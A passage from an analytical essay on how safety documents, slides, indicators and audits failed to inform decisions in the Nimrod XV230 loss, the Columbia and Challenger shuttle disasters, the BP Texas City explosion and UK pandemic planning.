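BAE Systems, successor to the aircraft's original maker, carried out the first two phases of the safety case from 2001. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, a figure Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, quotes from the review.

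BAE's engineers had to list the aircraft's hazards, assess each one and show what controlled it. They left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot duct, was in both groups. It had been identified, but nobody had properly worked out how likely the fire was or what would prevent it.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately withheld how many hazards remained open. According to the 2017 speech, the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Anyone who read the reports could have counted the open hazards, but the project team had given the task to a relatively junior person and did not read the reports carefully.

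As the independent adviser, QinetiQ was supposed to catch such problems. It sent someone to the critical meeting who had not been properly briefed and asked no intelligent questions, and it later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. Three organisations approved the safety case, but the second and third approvals added almost no evidence to the first. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures.

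The project team still had to rate the outstanding hazards, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable" and that a higher grade would have warranted further action. The rating therefore described the hazard badly and removed the reason to examine it, although nobody had yet done so.

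The Nimrod case failed at each of the first three steps between a danger and a decision. The engineers never established how dangerous the duct was, the handover briefing left out how much work was unfinished, and the people given the documents did not read them. No manager knowingly accepted the danger.

A better format might have helped a little, because the project team would have found it harder to sign if the first page had stated that 40% of the hazards were open, including a possible catastrophic fire. But BAE would have had to write that page, and if Haddon-Cave is right about the meetings, BAE did not want its customer to notice the open hazards. A rule against signing while any potentially fatal hazard was open would have been stronger than a new layout. Even that rule would have depended on honest ratings, because the team could have satisfied it by calling H73 tolerable, as it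 later did.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to a belief among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Anyone who believes this will regard an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, whereas someone unsure whether the aircraft is safe would see a need to keep looking for something that might kill the crew.

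The Nimrod's record, like the chemical plant's three years without a leak, could owe a lot to luck. A fleet with a 1 in 30 chance each year of losing an aircraft to a particular fault would still have about a 36% chance of going 30 years without such a loss. The record also included years when the aircraft was equipped and used differently. It flew without permanent refuelling equipment for about the first 20 years, and the RAF used it much more heavily from the late 1990s, when the airframes were old.

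The record wasn't even clean, since there had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. Haddon-Cave described these as a case of "normalisation of deviance", a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in a study of the Challenger disaster. It means that people come to treat a fault as normal when it recurs without terrible consequences. Each harmless leak made the next one less worrying, although any leak could be dangerous if the fuel reached the hot pipe.

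The belief also determined what the writers looked for. Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases for arguing that an aircraft is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He warned that Goal Structuring Notation can encourage this, because the diagram starts with the claim the writers are supposed to prove. The finished Nimrod case was an extreme example of the enabling devices described in the 2022 paper by Hutchinson and colleagues, because it helped keep the fleet flying but had little connection with the fire risk.

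### "Risk cases"

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that writers would think about managing risk and not assume safety. He said they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one case, backed by a single risk register.

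These proposals were meant to fix specific faults. Military safety cases were often long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices. The cases also gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. No one from RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped write the Nimrod safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Auditors of safety cases tended to check whether the writers had followed the process, not whether the argument was good.

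Haddon-Cave also drew on the work of John McDermid and Tim Kelly at the University of York. They advised that a safety case for an old aircraft should identify the hazards, find the ones with inadequate controls, and help managers decide where to spend money first. Writers should not try to reconstruct the case that was needed when the aircraft was new. The case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and not that "the system is safe", since operators normally have to accept some limits on how they use a system. Writers following this advice could report an open hazard as a finding, rather than treat it as an embarrassment as in the Nimrod case.

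Involving mechanics seems the most promising proposal, because they know where fuel actually leaks. Shortening a document makes it easier to read but can also remove the awkward parts. The handover presentation was presumably far shorter than BAE's reports, and it left out the open hazards. Haddon-Cave noted that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints several years earlier about bureaucratic safety cases, outside consultants and audits that focused on paperwork, so knowing about these faults was evidently not enough to prevent them.

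In a 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations, including the new approach to safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a later manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as its example. Nobody has compared the safety of aircraft with the old and new kinds of safety case.

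### Who was to blame, and since when

The review criticised ten people: three at BAE, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officers who had run the ministry's logistics organisation. *Nimrod Review*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, quotes Haddon-Cave's defence that he named people only where it was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest".

Haddon-Cave dated the decline in the ministry's attention to airworthiness from a 1998 defence review. The chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes repeated reorganisation and a target for the logistics organisation to cut its output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06. Critics say the decline began a decade earlier. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a page on a campaign website about the subject, traces it to a policy that the RAF's supply branch developed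 in 1987 and issued in January 1988. The page accuses Haddon-Cave of ignoring audits that had reported the damage throughout the 1990s. It also defends Baber, who had to commission a safety case from scratch because earlier officers had not maintained one.

The same critics object in *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* that the review blamed General Sir Sam Cowan for the 20% savings but praised an RAF chief engineer who had been in post during three consecutive cuts of 28% to the direct airworthiness budget. If each cut applied to what the previous one had left, 37% of the budget remained. The critics' account is not neutral, but the review itself quotes a 1998 report that warned of "ever-reducing resources", which suggests that the reductions were already well under way by then. An earlier start would spread the blame among more people, though it wouldn't excuse anyone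 who signed reports without reading them.

### Columbia: what the slide told managers

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* lists the causes Haddon-Cave found common to the Nimrod and Columbia disasters. One was "PowerPoint engineering", the habit of briefing managers with slides instead of technical reports. Columbia is the most famous example.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure. All seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives as much weight to NASA's organisation as to the foam.

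During the flight, a group of NASA and contractor engineers called the Debris Assessment Team tried to estimate the damage. They used Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had checked it against pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches. Within the tested range, Crater predicted more damage than actually occurred, so engineers called it "conservative", meaning that its errors were on the safe side.

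Crater's formula predicts a depth that rises with the projectile's length to the power 0.45 and its diameter to the power 0.55. The largest test cylinder was 3 inches long and three-eighths of an inch across, while the one in the Columbia analysis was 20 inches long and 6 inches across. That difference in size alone multiplies the predicted depth by about 11. Crater produces a prediction for a projectile of any size, and its output doesn't show whether that size has been tested. The board wrote that Crater's precision is unknown outside the tested range, so nobody could assume that its errors were still on the safe side.

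The team presented its analysis on slides from Boeing, one of the contractors. One slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" and had 11 short sentences below the title. Including the title, the text had six levels of importance, marked by indents and different bullets.

| Position on the slide | Content | What a manager needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The test data indicate "conservatism" | This was true only for small pieces |
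| Upper lines | Crater had predicted too much penetration of the tile coating | The tests stopped at 3 cubic inches |
| Middle lines | Foam with enough mass and speed can get through the coating and do significant damage | This piece may have had enough of both |
| Last lines | The flight condition is "significantly outside" the tests: 1,920 cubic inches against 3 | The model may be useless here |

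The last line gave the engineers' estimate of the foam's volume, which was 640 times that of the test pieces. The slide gave both volumes but not their ratio, which later analysis lowered to 400. Edward Tufte of Yale University, an expert on the presentation of information, analysed the slide for the board and suggested retitling it "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone aboard.

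The board found it easy to understand how a senior manager could read this slide and not realise that lives were at stake. A manager who read only the title would have concluded that the engineers' estimates were cautious, when nearly the opposite was true.

The slide was also about the wrong part of the wing, which no rearrangement would have fixed. It covered tiles, but the foam hit a panel of reinforced carbon on the leading edge. In his note on the slide, Tufte himself attributes the loss of Columbia to damaged tiles. Engineers had a separate formula for the carbon panels, based on tests with small cylinders of ice, but it also had a narrow range.

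### The requests for images

The slide's influence depends partly on when managers saw it. On Friday 17 January, the second day of the flight, engineers reviewing film of the launch noticed the strike. None of the cameras had a clear view of the impact, and one was out of focus because its lens was poorly maintained. Bob Page, who chaired the group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, about getting the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Hale agreed, and pursued the request on the fifth day, according to NASA's own case study (2013).

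By then managers had largely made up their minds. On the Friday afternoon, a technical manager at the contractor United Space Alliance wrote in an email that the carbon panels were "extremely resilient", and that the shuttle could re-enter safely once even with a hole in them. One recipient, Bill Reeves, met a senior NASA manager. According to a log entry at 4:28 that afternoon, concern was low because the panels were tough and a single re-entry would be safe, and nobody would work on the problem over the holiday weekend. According to another entry, there was "no rush". The analysis had not yet started, and Boeing's engineers did it over the weekend anyway.

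NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team" with defined responsibilities whenever an event fell outside previous experience, as this one did. Nobody gave the Debris Assessment Team that status, so no manager was in charge of it, and its only instruction was to report by 24 January. In a 2003 briefing that SpaceRef published, mission managers said that engineers usually briefed the Mission Evaluation Room, a support office, and the important points then went on to the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions. The slide's first readers therefore lacked the authority to act on it.

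NASA engineers and managers made three requests for images, and the board counted at least eight more missed opportunities to find the damage. On 22 January, the seventh day of the mission, managers called off the approach to the military. Aviation Week's *Management Tangle* reported that Sally Ride, a former astronaut on the board, partly blamed a "tangle" in NASA's management processes. Because of the refusal, the engineers had to prove that the wing was dangerously damaged without the images that could have shown it. The board said this reversed the burden of proof, because in high-risk work the people who want to proceed should have to show that it is safe.

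That rule can affect the decision more than any slide. Suppose the engineers can say only that the chance of fatal damage is between 1% and 30%. That range gives managers a compelling reason to get pictures if they need proof of safety, but a reason to carry on if they need proof of danger.

According to a study in the board's report, another shuttle, Atlantis, might have reached the crew before their supplies ran out if managers had known about the damage by about the seventh day of the flight. The team's briefing was due on the ninth day, two days after managers had stopped the search for pictures.

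So the slide was a clear failure at the third step, in which the reader misunderstands the document's contents, but it cannot explain why managers refused the images. There were also failures at the first step. Nobody established during the flight that the carbon panel had a hole. But according to the board's findings, as published by Spaceflight Now, the available information was adequate to work out the foam's effect even without good pictures. Better software for large impacts existed, but Boeing and NASA had not approved it because of the time needed to check its results against tests.

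A better slide on 24 January would probably have come too late to save the crew, although it could have reopened the question of pictures and given NASA a week to attempt something risky. The same message on the fifth day would have had a much better chance. Government Executive's *Trial and Error* (2006) includes advice from Justin Kerr, who led the debris transport analysis, to put the bottom line at the top and recommend an action. For Columbia, that might have read: "We cannot tell whether the wing is safe. The foam was hundreds of times larger than anything we have tested. We need pictures before re-entry." This message is better mainly because it includes a request. It is uncertain whether it would have worked, because managers had believed since the second day that foam could not hurt the wing.

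That belief also appeared in earlier NASA documents. Foam had struck a booster rocket on a flight in late 2002, and NASA accepted the risk at the review before the next launch by restating earlier assessments. NASA did not discuss the strike at the review before Columbia's launch. During Columbia's flight, the chair of the Mission Management Team looked up the reasoning for accepting the risk and called it "lousy" in an email. The board wrote that information gets "rolled-up" as it rises through an organisation, and that repeating a conclusion often enough can turn a problem into a non-problem.

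### Challenger: the missing chart

Tufte had already made a bolder argument about an earlier shuttle, Challenger, which broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Its booster rockets were built from stacked segments, and two rubber-like O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The primary ring was supposed to hold the gas, and the secondary ring was a backup.

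A year earlier, on a launch that followed several very cold days, hot gas had blown past the primary ring in two joints and reached the backup. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C). The forecast air temperature for Challenger's launch was 26 to 29°F, a little below freezing. The evening before the launch, the engineers told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch below 53°F, and their managers at first backed them. After NASA asked the company to reconsider, the managers talked privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

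In *Visual Explanations*, Tufte argued that the engineers' 13 charts failed because none of them plotted damage against temperature. They gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier launches. Gas had got past an O-ring in both, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F, which allowed NASA to object that cold was not the cause. Tufte instead proposed a scatterplot with one point per launch, showing temperature on the horizontal axis and an index of O-ring damage on the vertical axis. The 53°F launch scores 11 on this index and the 75°F launch scores 4. The plot also includes launches without damage, which matter because most were in warmer weather. The temperature forecast for Challenger's launch is far to the left of every point.

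With that chart, Tufte wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". The software designer Bruce Tognazzini went further and wrote that the chart would have eliminated all doubt and saved the astronauts. But the chart could not have eliminated all doubt, because all 24 launches on it had succeeded. It could show a worrying trend but not that the next launch would fail.

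### The engineers' reply

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* that Tufte had misread what the engineers knew and what they were arguing. Roger Boisjoly was one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch, so he was defending his own conduct, but he also knew what had been discussed that night.

They first argue that the engineers could not have drawn the chart because they did not have the ring temperatures. Boisjoly had included them in a list of data he requested in September 1985, but he received none of it. The air temperature at launch would not have been enough, because a ring warms and cools slowly. At the January 1985 launch, the air was at 64°F and the rings were at 53°F. At the launch with rings at 75°F, the air was at 78°F.

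Robison and colleagues say that Tufte plotted ring temperatures and air temperatures on the same axis. If they are right, his chart exaggerates how unusual the worst launch was, because it plots that launch at its ring temperature, 53°F, and most of the others at their air temperatures. Plotted by air temperature, the worst launch would be at 64°F.

They also argue that Tufte's index measures the wrong thing. It combines several kinds of damage, including erosion, in which hot gas eats into a ring. The engineers mainly feared "blow-by", in which a ring fails to seal and gas rushes past it. After the 53°F launch, the grease between the rings was black over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two joints. After the 75°F launch, it was light grey over 30 to 40 degrees. NASA saw the two launches as a counterexample, but to the engineers they suggested that the rings sealed badly in mild weather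 and worse in the cold.

A simple laboratory test supported this. The engineer Arnie Thompson squeezed a ring between two plates, moved the plates slightly apart, and measured how long the ring took to spring back into contact. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it took 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it took more than ten minutes. These figures are a better argument against launching at 29°F than a damage index, because they show how the cold could cause a leak.

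Other evidence pointed the opposite way. Thiokol had fired four full-size motors on the ground with rings at 47 to 50°F, and the seals had held. Tufte dismissed these tests because the motors never flew. Robison and colleagues reply that firing a motor strapped down on its side stresses the joints more than a launch does. If so, the four tests belong on Tufte's chart as undamaged points colder than any flight plotted there, and his trend looks less convincing. Robison and colleagues are defending the engineers' competence, but their argument also weakens the engineers' case.

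Temperature had not been the obvious suspect either. Seven of the 24 flights had O-ring trouble, in different joints and at different positions around them. The engineers had also suspected the putty that protected the rings, whose formula had changed, and the air pressure used in leak tests, which had gone up from 50 to as much as 200 pounds per square inch. Tufte knew to plot the damage against temperature because he was writing after the accident. Still, by the evening of the teleconference the engineers were basing their recommendation on temperature, and Tufte is right that they needed to present the temperature evidence as clearly as they could. Robison and colleagues accept that the presentation had flaws.

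### What a better chart could have changed

The most important part of the reply is about the decision itself. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned a Thiokol vice-president in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if a joint failed. Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the seals in August, and NASA chose to keep flying while engineers worked on a new design, because waiting for it would have taken about two years. The people at the teleconference already knew what was in the charts. The engineers had lost the argument for stopping all flights, so they argued only against launching outside the conditions they had experience of. They chose 53°F as the minimum because it was the lowest ring temperature they had for any flight.

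Robison and colleagues say the burden of proof then shifted, as it later did with Columbia, so that the engineers had to show the launch would fail. Participants disagreed about this, and one Thiokol engineer recalled the discussion as much like an ordinary review of whether the rocket was ready to fly.

Challenger was mainly a failure at the fourth step. The Thiokol engineers gave a clear recommendation, and their managers understood it well enough to accept it before reversing their decision. Columbia's slide, by contrast, contained no request. Challenger also involved a failure at the second step, because the temperatures Boisjoly had asked for never reached the engineers' charts. A better chart could have helped the engineers answer the objection about 75°F, and that might have kept their managers on their side. But Tufte's certainty isn't justified, because NASA had already heard that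 the joints could kill a crew and had decided to fly.

The launch also broke a temperature limit that could be checked without a chart. According to Robison and colleagues, the boosters were certified only down to 40°F, and the forecast was at least 11 degrees colder.

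## Accident inquiries: indicators, audits and risk registers

BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Its managers had been receiving warnings for about three years, whereas Challenger's managers had one evening to weigh one warning. Most of the warnings at Texas City came in routine documents, such as performance indicators, audits, consultants' studies and annual plans, which managers read when they have no urgent decision to make.

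*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, covers the causes of the explosion. At the agency's urging, BP also appointed an independent panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, to review safety at all five of its American refineries. The remit of the Baker Panel, as it is usually called, did not include assigning blame or finding the cause of the explosion (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

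### The explosion

Operators were restarting a unit that processes petrol components when they overfilled a distillation tower. At 1:04 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control-room display showed 7.9 feet. Technicians had probably calibrated the level gauge from an out-of-date data sheet, and a separate high-level alarm failed. The relief valves then opened and sent liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases. The drum overflowed through an open stack with no flare to burn off the vapour, which an idling vehicle probably ignited.

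In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range the gauge could measure. The operators had not reported this, and managers had not looked at the computer records that showed it.

Most of the dead and injured had no need to be near the unit during a startup. BP required a safety review beforehand, with a signature to confirm that non-essential people had left, but nobody carried it out. Many of the victims were working in or around temporary trailers. Glavan and Palaneeswaran (2015), in *Consequence-Based Decision Making in a Risk-Based Regulated Regime*, describe how the site used a risk assessment to override a BP rule that trailers should stand 350 feet away, and allowed one as close as 121 feet. The assessors lacked the necessary expertise and started from the location the site wanted. Following the rule would have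 reduced the harm but not prevented all of it, since later modelling suggested that the blast would still have badly deformed a trailer at 340 feet.

### Why injury rates were the wrong indicator

BP judged the refinery's safety mainly by its injury rates. The most important was the recordable injury rate, the number of nonfatal injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. Most of these injuries come from falls, cuts and similar mishaps. Process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, is a separate job that depends on things like sound pipes and working alarms.

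Suppose two refineries each have 2,000 workers and 20 recordable injuries a year, so both report a rate of 1 per 100 workers. One has a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion each year and the other a 1 in 20 chance. The first has a 97% chance of going three years without an explosion and the second an 86% chance, and until one happens their injury rates look the same. If the second refinery halves its falls, its rate drops to about 0.5, but its pipes are no safer. Postponing maintenance could make a leak more likely while lowering the injury rate, because fewer people would be working with tools and ladders.

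BP had good reason to know this. After a large fire and two other serious incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, HSE found that BP had drawn wrong conclusions about major accidents from its figures on lost working time. In 2004 three BP engineers, including Texas City's process safety manager, made the same point in a published article.

The injury rate nevertheless influenced decisions. For 2003–04 it was the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme, where safety counted for 10% and cost for 50%. In July 2004 the refinery told a visiting executive that its rate was the "best ever", although three people died there that year. A BP vice-president's account is unusually direct evidence that the indicator led to inaction. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the vice-president said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because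 injury rates had improved.

### What the other indicators showed

BP also collected figures that were closer to the danger. These are the ones for Texas City in the three years before the explosion:

| Indicator | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks ("loss of containment") | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| Process safety actions closed (target 90%) | 95% | Not given | 79% |

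Leaks at Texas City rose by 52% in two years. If leaks had occurred independently and at a steady rate, two yearly totals of this size would typically differ by about 30 through chance. The actual difference was 208. Better reporting might explain part of the rise, but a control chart would have given managers a strong reason to investigate. BP's other four American refineries each reported no more than about 100 leaks in any year, although Texas City was the most complex of the five.

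Overdue inspections were a less reliable guide. The backlog fell in 2003, so a dashboard that showed only this measure would have looked encouraging. The refineries also counted the backlog differently. At the end of 2003, the refinery at Whiting, Indiana, had either 442 or 68,164 overdue piping inspections, depending on whether one counted whole piping systems or the individual points where inspectors measure pipe thickness. The refinery at Cherry Point, Washington, reported almost no overdue inspections, yet consultants visiting for the Baker Panel found several vessels and many pipes overdue for inspection.

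The figures lost detail as they moved up the company. Staff combined the refineries' data, so the refining and marketing division's formal report no longer showed results for individual sites. In 2003 BP's central safety staff told a committee of the company's directors that they would monitor leaks and overdue inspections, but their report the next year gave neither figure. The division's report to the chief executive for 2004 praised "real advancements" in safety and did not mention the three deaths at Texas City or the year's three major incidents.

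### The warnings that reached managers

Plenty of bad news did get through by other routes. The Chemical Safety Board found warnings in at least five kinds of document:

| Date | Form | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Study shared with executives in London | Concern about a major accident after more than 80 releases in two years | Spending mainly on docks, tanks and utilities, not process units |
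| September 2003 | Company safety audit | Equipment in poor condition and overdue actions tolerated | A campaign to make workers follow the rules |
| August 2004 | Presentation to plant managers | Texas City had over 90% of that year's process safety losses in BP refining | A target for closing process safety actions, added in early 2005 |
| January 2005 | Consultants' survey of 1,080 employees | Exceptional fear of a catastrophe | Site leaders accepted the findings and briefed visiting executives |
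| 15 March 2005 | Annual safety plan | The site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" | The explosion, eight days later |

The last warning added little to what the site's past death rate already suggested. Twenty-three people had died there in 30 years, or about 0.77 a year. If the deaths had been independent, the chance of at least one in the next 18 months would have been 1 − e^(−0.77 × 1.5), or about 68%, even with no new danger. The chance would have been lower if several people had died in the same accidents. The plan was right that the refinery was deadly, but a manager could not tell from its forecast that an explosion was more likely than a fall.

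The warnings were also general. They described worn equipment, poor training and tight budgets across a huge site, but none identified the blowdown drum as the thing to fix before the next startup. The refinery's 2003 list of its 80 greatest major-accident risks included neither the drum nor the unit that later exploded. A separate environmental assessment ranked releases through the site's blowdown drums second among its concerns. People at the refinery therefore knew that the drums could release hydrocarbons into the air but had not treated this as a leading threat to life.

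So for this hazard, the documents failed at the first of the four steps between a danger and a decision, and for the state of the refinery as a whole they failed at the fourth. Executives knew the refinery was in bad shape. In February 2005 visiting vice-presidents saw the survey's findings, the year's deaths and the poor record on closing safety actions. At that meeting the refinery's managers asked for $41 million of the cuts to be restored, but in the following year's budget. Nobody there seems to have asked whether any unit should stop until somebody had checked it, and a list of site-wide problems does not naturally lead people to ask that.

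### What the auditors found, and why the work stayed undone

American law requires process safety audits at least every three years. Auditors from other BP sites spent a week examining the Texas City refinery in 2001 and again in 2004. In 2001 they found that 9% of the recommendations from the refinery's hazard studies were still open, some of them since 1993, and that operating procedures did not match what people did. In 2004 they found that 20% of open safety actions were overdue. They also reported that many relief valves had no engineering records showing they were the right size, a problem the refinery had known about for roughly ten years.

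Neither audit had a finding about the unit that exploded. The auditors looked mainly at management systems and sampled the process units, so they could easily miss a faulty alarm on one tower. But several of the general problems they reported, including outdated procedures and poor maintenance, contributed to the explosion. They also reported overdue equipment inspections in both audits, and the Baker Panel took such repeat findings as a sign that BP was not correcting the underlying causes.

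Spending cuts are part of the explanation. A review that BP commissioned in 2002 found that the refinery's total maintenance spending had fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and linked the fall to the state of the equipment. In 1999 BP had set a target of cutting costs by 25%. One refinery head thought the target unsafe and refused to meet it in full, but Texas City came close to doing so. In late 2004 executives asked for another 25% cut, this time in capital spending, and the refinery's head got less than half of the money restored.

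Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by 33% in 2003–04, largely because equipment kept breaking. A benchmarking firm's figures then made matters worse when they showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than similar ones and its managers adopted a goal of closing the gap. High spending may be waste at a well-kept plant, but at a run-down plant it may be the cost of repairing years of neglect, and the benchmark could not show which it was.

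BP stopped counting the closure of process safety actions in its bonus formula in 2003, and the process safety manager said the closure rate had fallen since. The Baker Panel counted nine plant managers since 1997, so whoever accepted an audit finding had often left before the work was due. Maintenance staff could also close a work order without doing the work.

In 2004 BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 safety audits from across the company and reported widespread tolerance of rule-breaking, weak leadership, poor safety systems and insufficient monitoring. The head of refining and marketing concentrated on the rule-breaking, which was easier than addressing the whole problem. At Texas City this led to training and discipline for workers, but following the rules for lifting loads and entering tanks would not protect them from a corroded pipe.

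### Nine ways that audits fail

Investigators have made similar complaints about audits after many other accidents. For *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) searched 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what an audit could have done but did not. They identified nine kinds of failure and sorted them into four groups.

In one group of accidents, audits misled managers about which threats mattered. HSE listed inadequate auditing among the reasons BP had not grasped the potential for a major accident at Grangemouth, along with BP's misplaced trust in lost-time accident figures.

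Other audits fail to prompt action on a known problem before it gets worse. The 2003 audit at Texas City reported poor equipment and a habit of leaving safety actions overdue. That same year an inspector recommended examining the outlet pipe of a furnace, but nobody did. Workers later found that the pipe had thinned, but the refinery restarted the unit without repairing it. The pipe ruptured in March 2004 and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. The decision to restart resembles the one about the missing X-ray film, except that here the bad result was already known.

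Another group of problems comes from confusion about what an audit is for. BP's process safety audits were meant to check whether a refinery met legal requirements, but the Baker Panel found that BP also relied on them to some extent to reduce risk, instead of a year-round system for doing so. A refinery could therefore rely mainly on outsiders' visits every three years to find out whether its safety measures worked.

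The remaining group consists of audits that focus on paperwork and neglect critical hazards, including those that "fail silently" by praising a site while missing the danger. After the huge fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, HSE found that auditors had checked whether a safety system existed but not whether anyone used it or whether it worked. Allford's *The process safety audit* quotes this finding alongside the Baker Panel's similar criticism of BP. It also reports a survey of large European companies, over half of which used only their own staff from other sites as auditors. Such auditors know where to look, but they may have come to accept the same faults at their own sites.

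The nine failures are a useful checklist for anyone commissioning an audit. They do not show how often audits fail, because Hutchinson and colleagues studied only accidents, which leaves out the audits that prevented one. They also reflect investigators' beliefs about what an audit could have achieved. A better audit at Texas City might have found the faulty alarm, but the refinery's managers knew before the startup that the level gauge was malfunctioning and did not have it repaired.

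### One worst case for a pandemic

Texas City's list of major risks left out the equipment that failed. Britain's National Risk Register, by contrast, for years ranked a pandemic among the gravest threats to the country, but the planning still went wrong. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, examined why in its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024).

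Officials assessed each risk using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event. Their pandemic scenario was influenza. The 2017 register gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths for a flu pandemic and, in a separate entry, up to 100 deaths for new infectious diseases. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, and more than 200,000 people in the UK died with it.

Britain had planned for 750,000 deaths from flu, but that plan left it poorly prepared to contain a less deadly disease. The plan largely assumed that the government could not stop the virus from spreading, so it dealt mostly with treating the sick and managing the deaths. The inquiry found that Britain lacked a system it could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected, and that planners had given little thought to preventing the spread. Such a system is worth building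 only if some plausible diseases can be contained, and planners who consider only one scenario have no reason to ask which ones. The severity rating was high enough, but it did not reflect that two equally severe diseases might need different preparations.

Choosing flu was reasonable, since it had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. But it was a mistake to choose only flu, especially after two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had caused deadly outbreaks abroad. The inquiry also found that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and that officials had been slow to act on the lessons of past exercises. As at Texas City, agreed actions had gone unfinished while other work took priority.

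The government has since broadened the register, replacing the flu entry in the 2023 edition with a pandemic caused by an unspecified respiratory disease. That edition still described only one worst case, with up to 840,000 deaths. In its response to the inquiry in January 2025, the government accepted the need to consider a wider range of scenarios, and that autumn it ran a national pandemic exercise called Pegasus. More scenarios will help only if they affect what the government buys and builds, such as laboratories that would be needed in only some pandemics.

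### How far to trust an inquiry

The Chemical Safety Board's slides, *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007), list 370 interviews and over 30,000 documents. Without them, nobody outside BP would know that executives had considered intervening and that the injury rate had reassured them.

Investigators looking back through 30,000 documents from any large refinery could probably find some alarming sentences. Le Coze and Dupré, in *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?*, point out that people inside an organisation never have the full view that an investigator has afterwards. They also cite a puzzle from earlier research: the conditions found before disasters would apply to almost any modern organisation, successful or not.

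Whether overdue safety actions warn of an explosion depends on how common they are at plants that don't explode. Suppose 10 plants in 1,000 explode, and inquiries find overdue actions at 9 of the 10. If 700 of the other 990 plants also have overdue actions, the chance of an explosion is 9 in 709 (1.3%) at plants with overdue actions and 1 in 291 (0.3%) at plants without them. Overdue actions are then a warning, but nearly 99% of the plants that have them do not explode. If the figure is 891 instead of 700, overdue actions are equally common at plants that explode and plants that don't, so they provide no warning. Inquiries into the explosions can show how many of the 10 plants had overdue actions, but not how many of the other 990 did.

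The Baker Panel studied Texas City and four other refineries that had not had such a disaster, and found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five. Overdue inspections and repeat audit findings therefore cannot by themselves explain why Texas City exploded and the others did not. The leak figures distinguish Texas City more clearly, but five refineries are too few to show that leaks predict explosions.

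Inquiries can also disagree. The Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting for much of what went wrong. The Baker Panel wrote that it lacked enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety for budgetary reasons. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported this as "no evidence" that BP had done so, which sounds much more as if the panel had cleared the company. The two bodies had different remits, and one can accept that budget cuts damaged the refinery without deciding whether anybody meant to sacrifice safety to save money.

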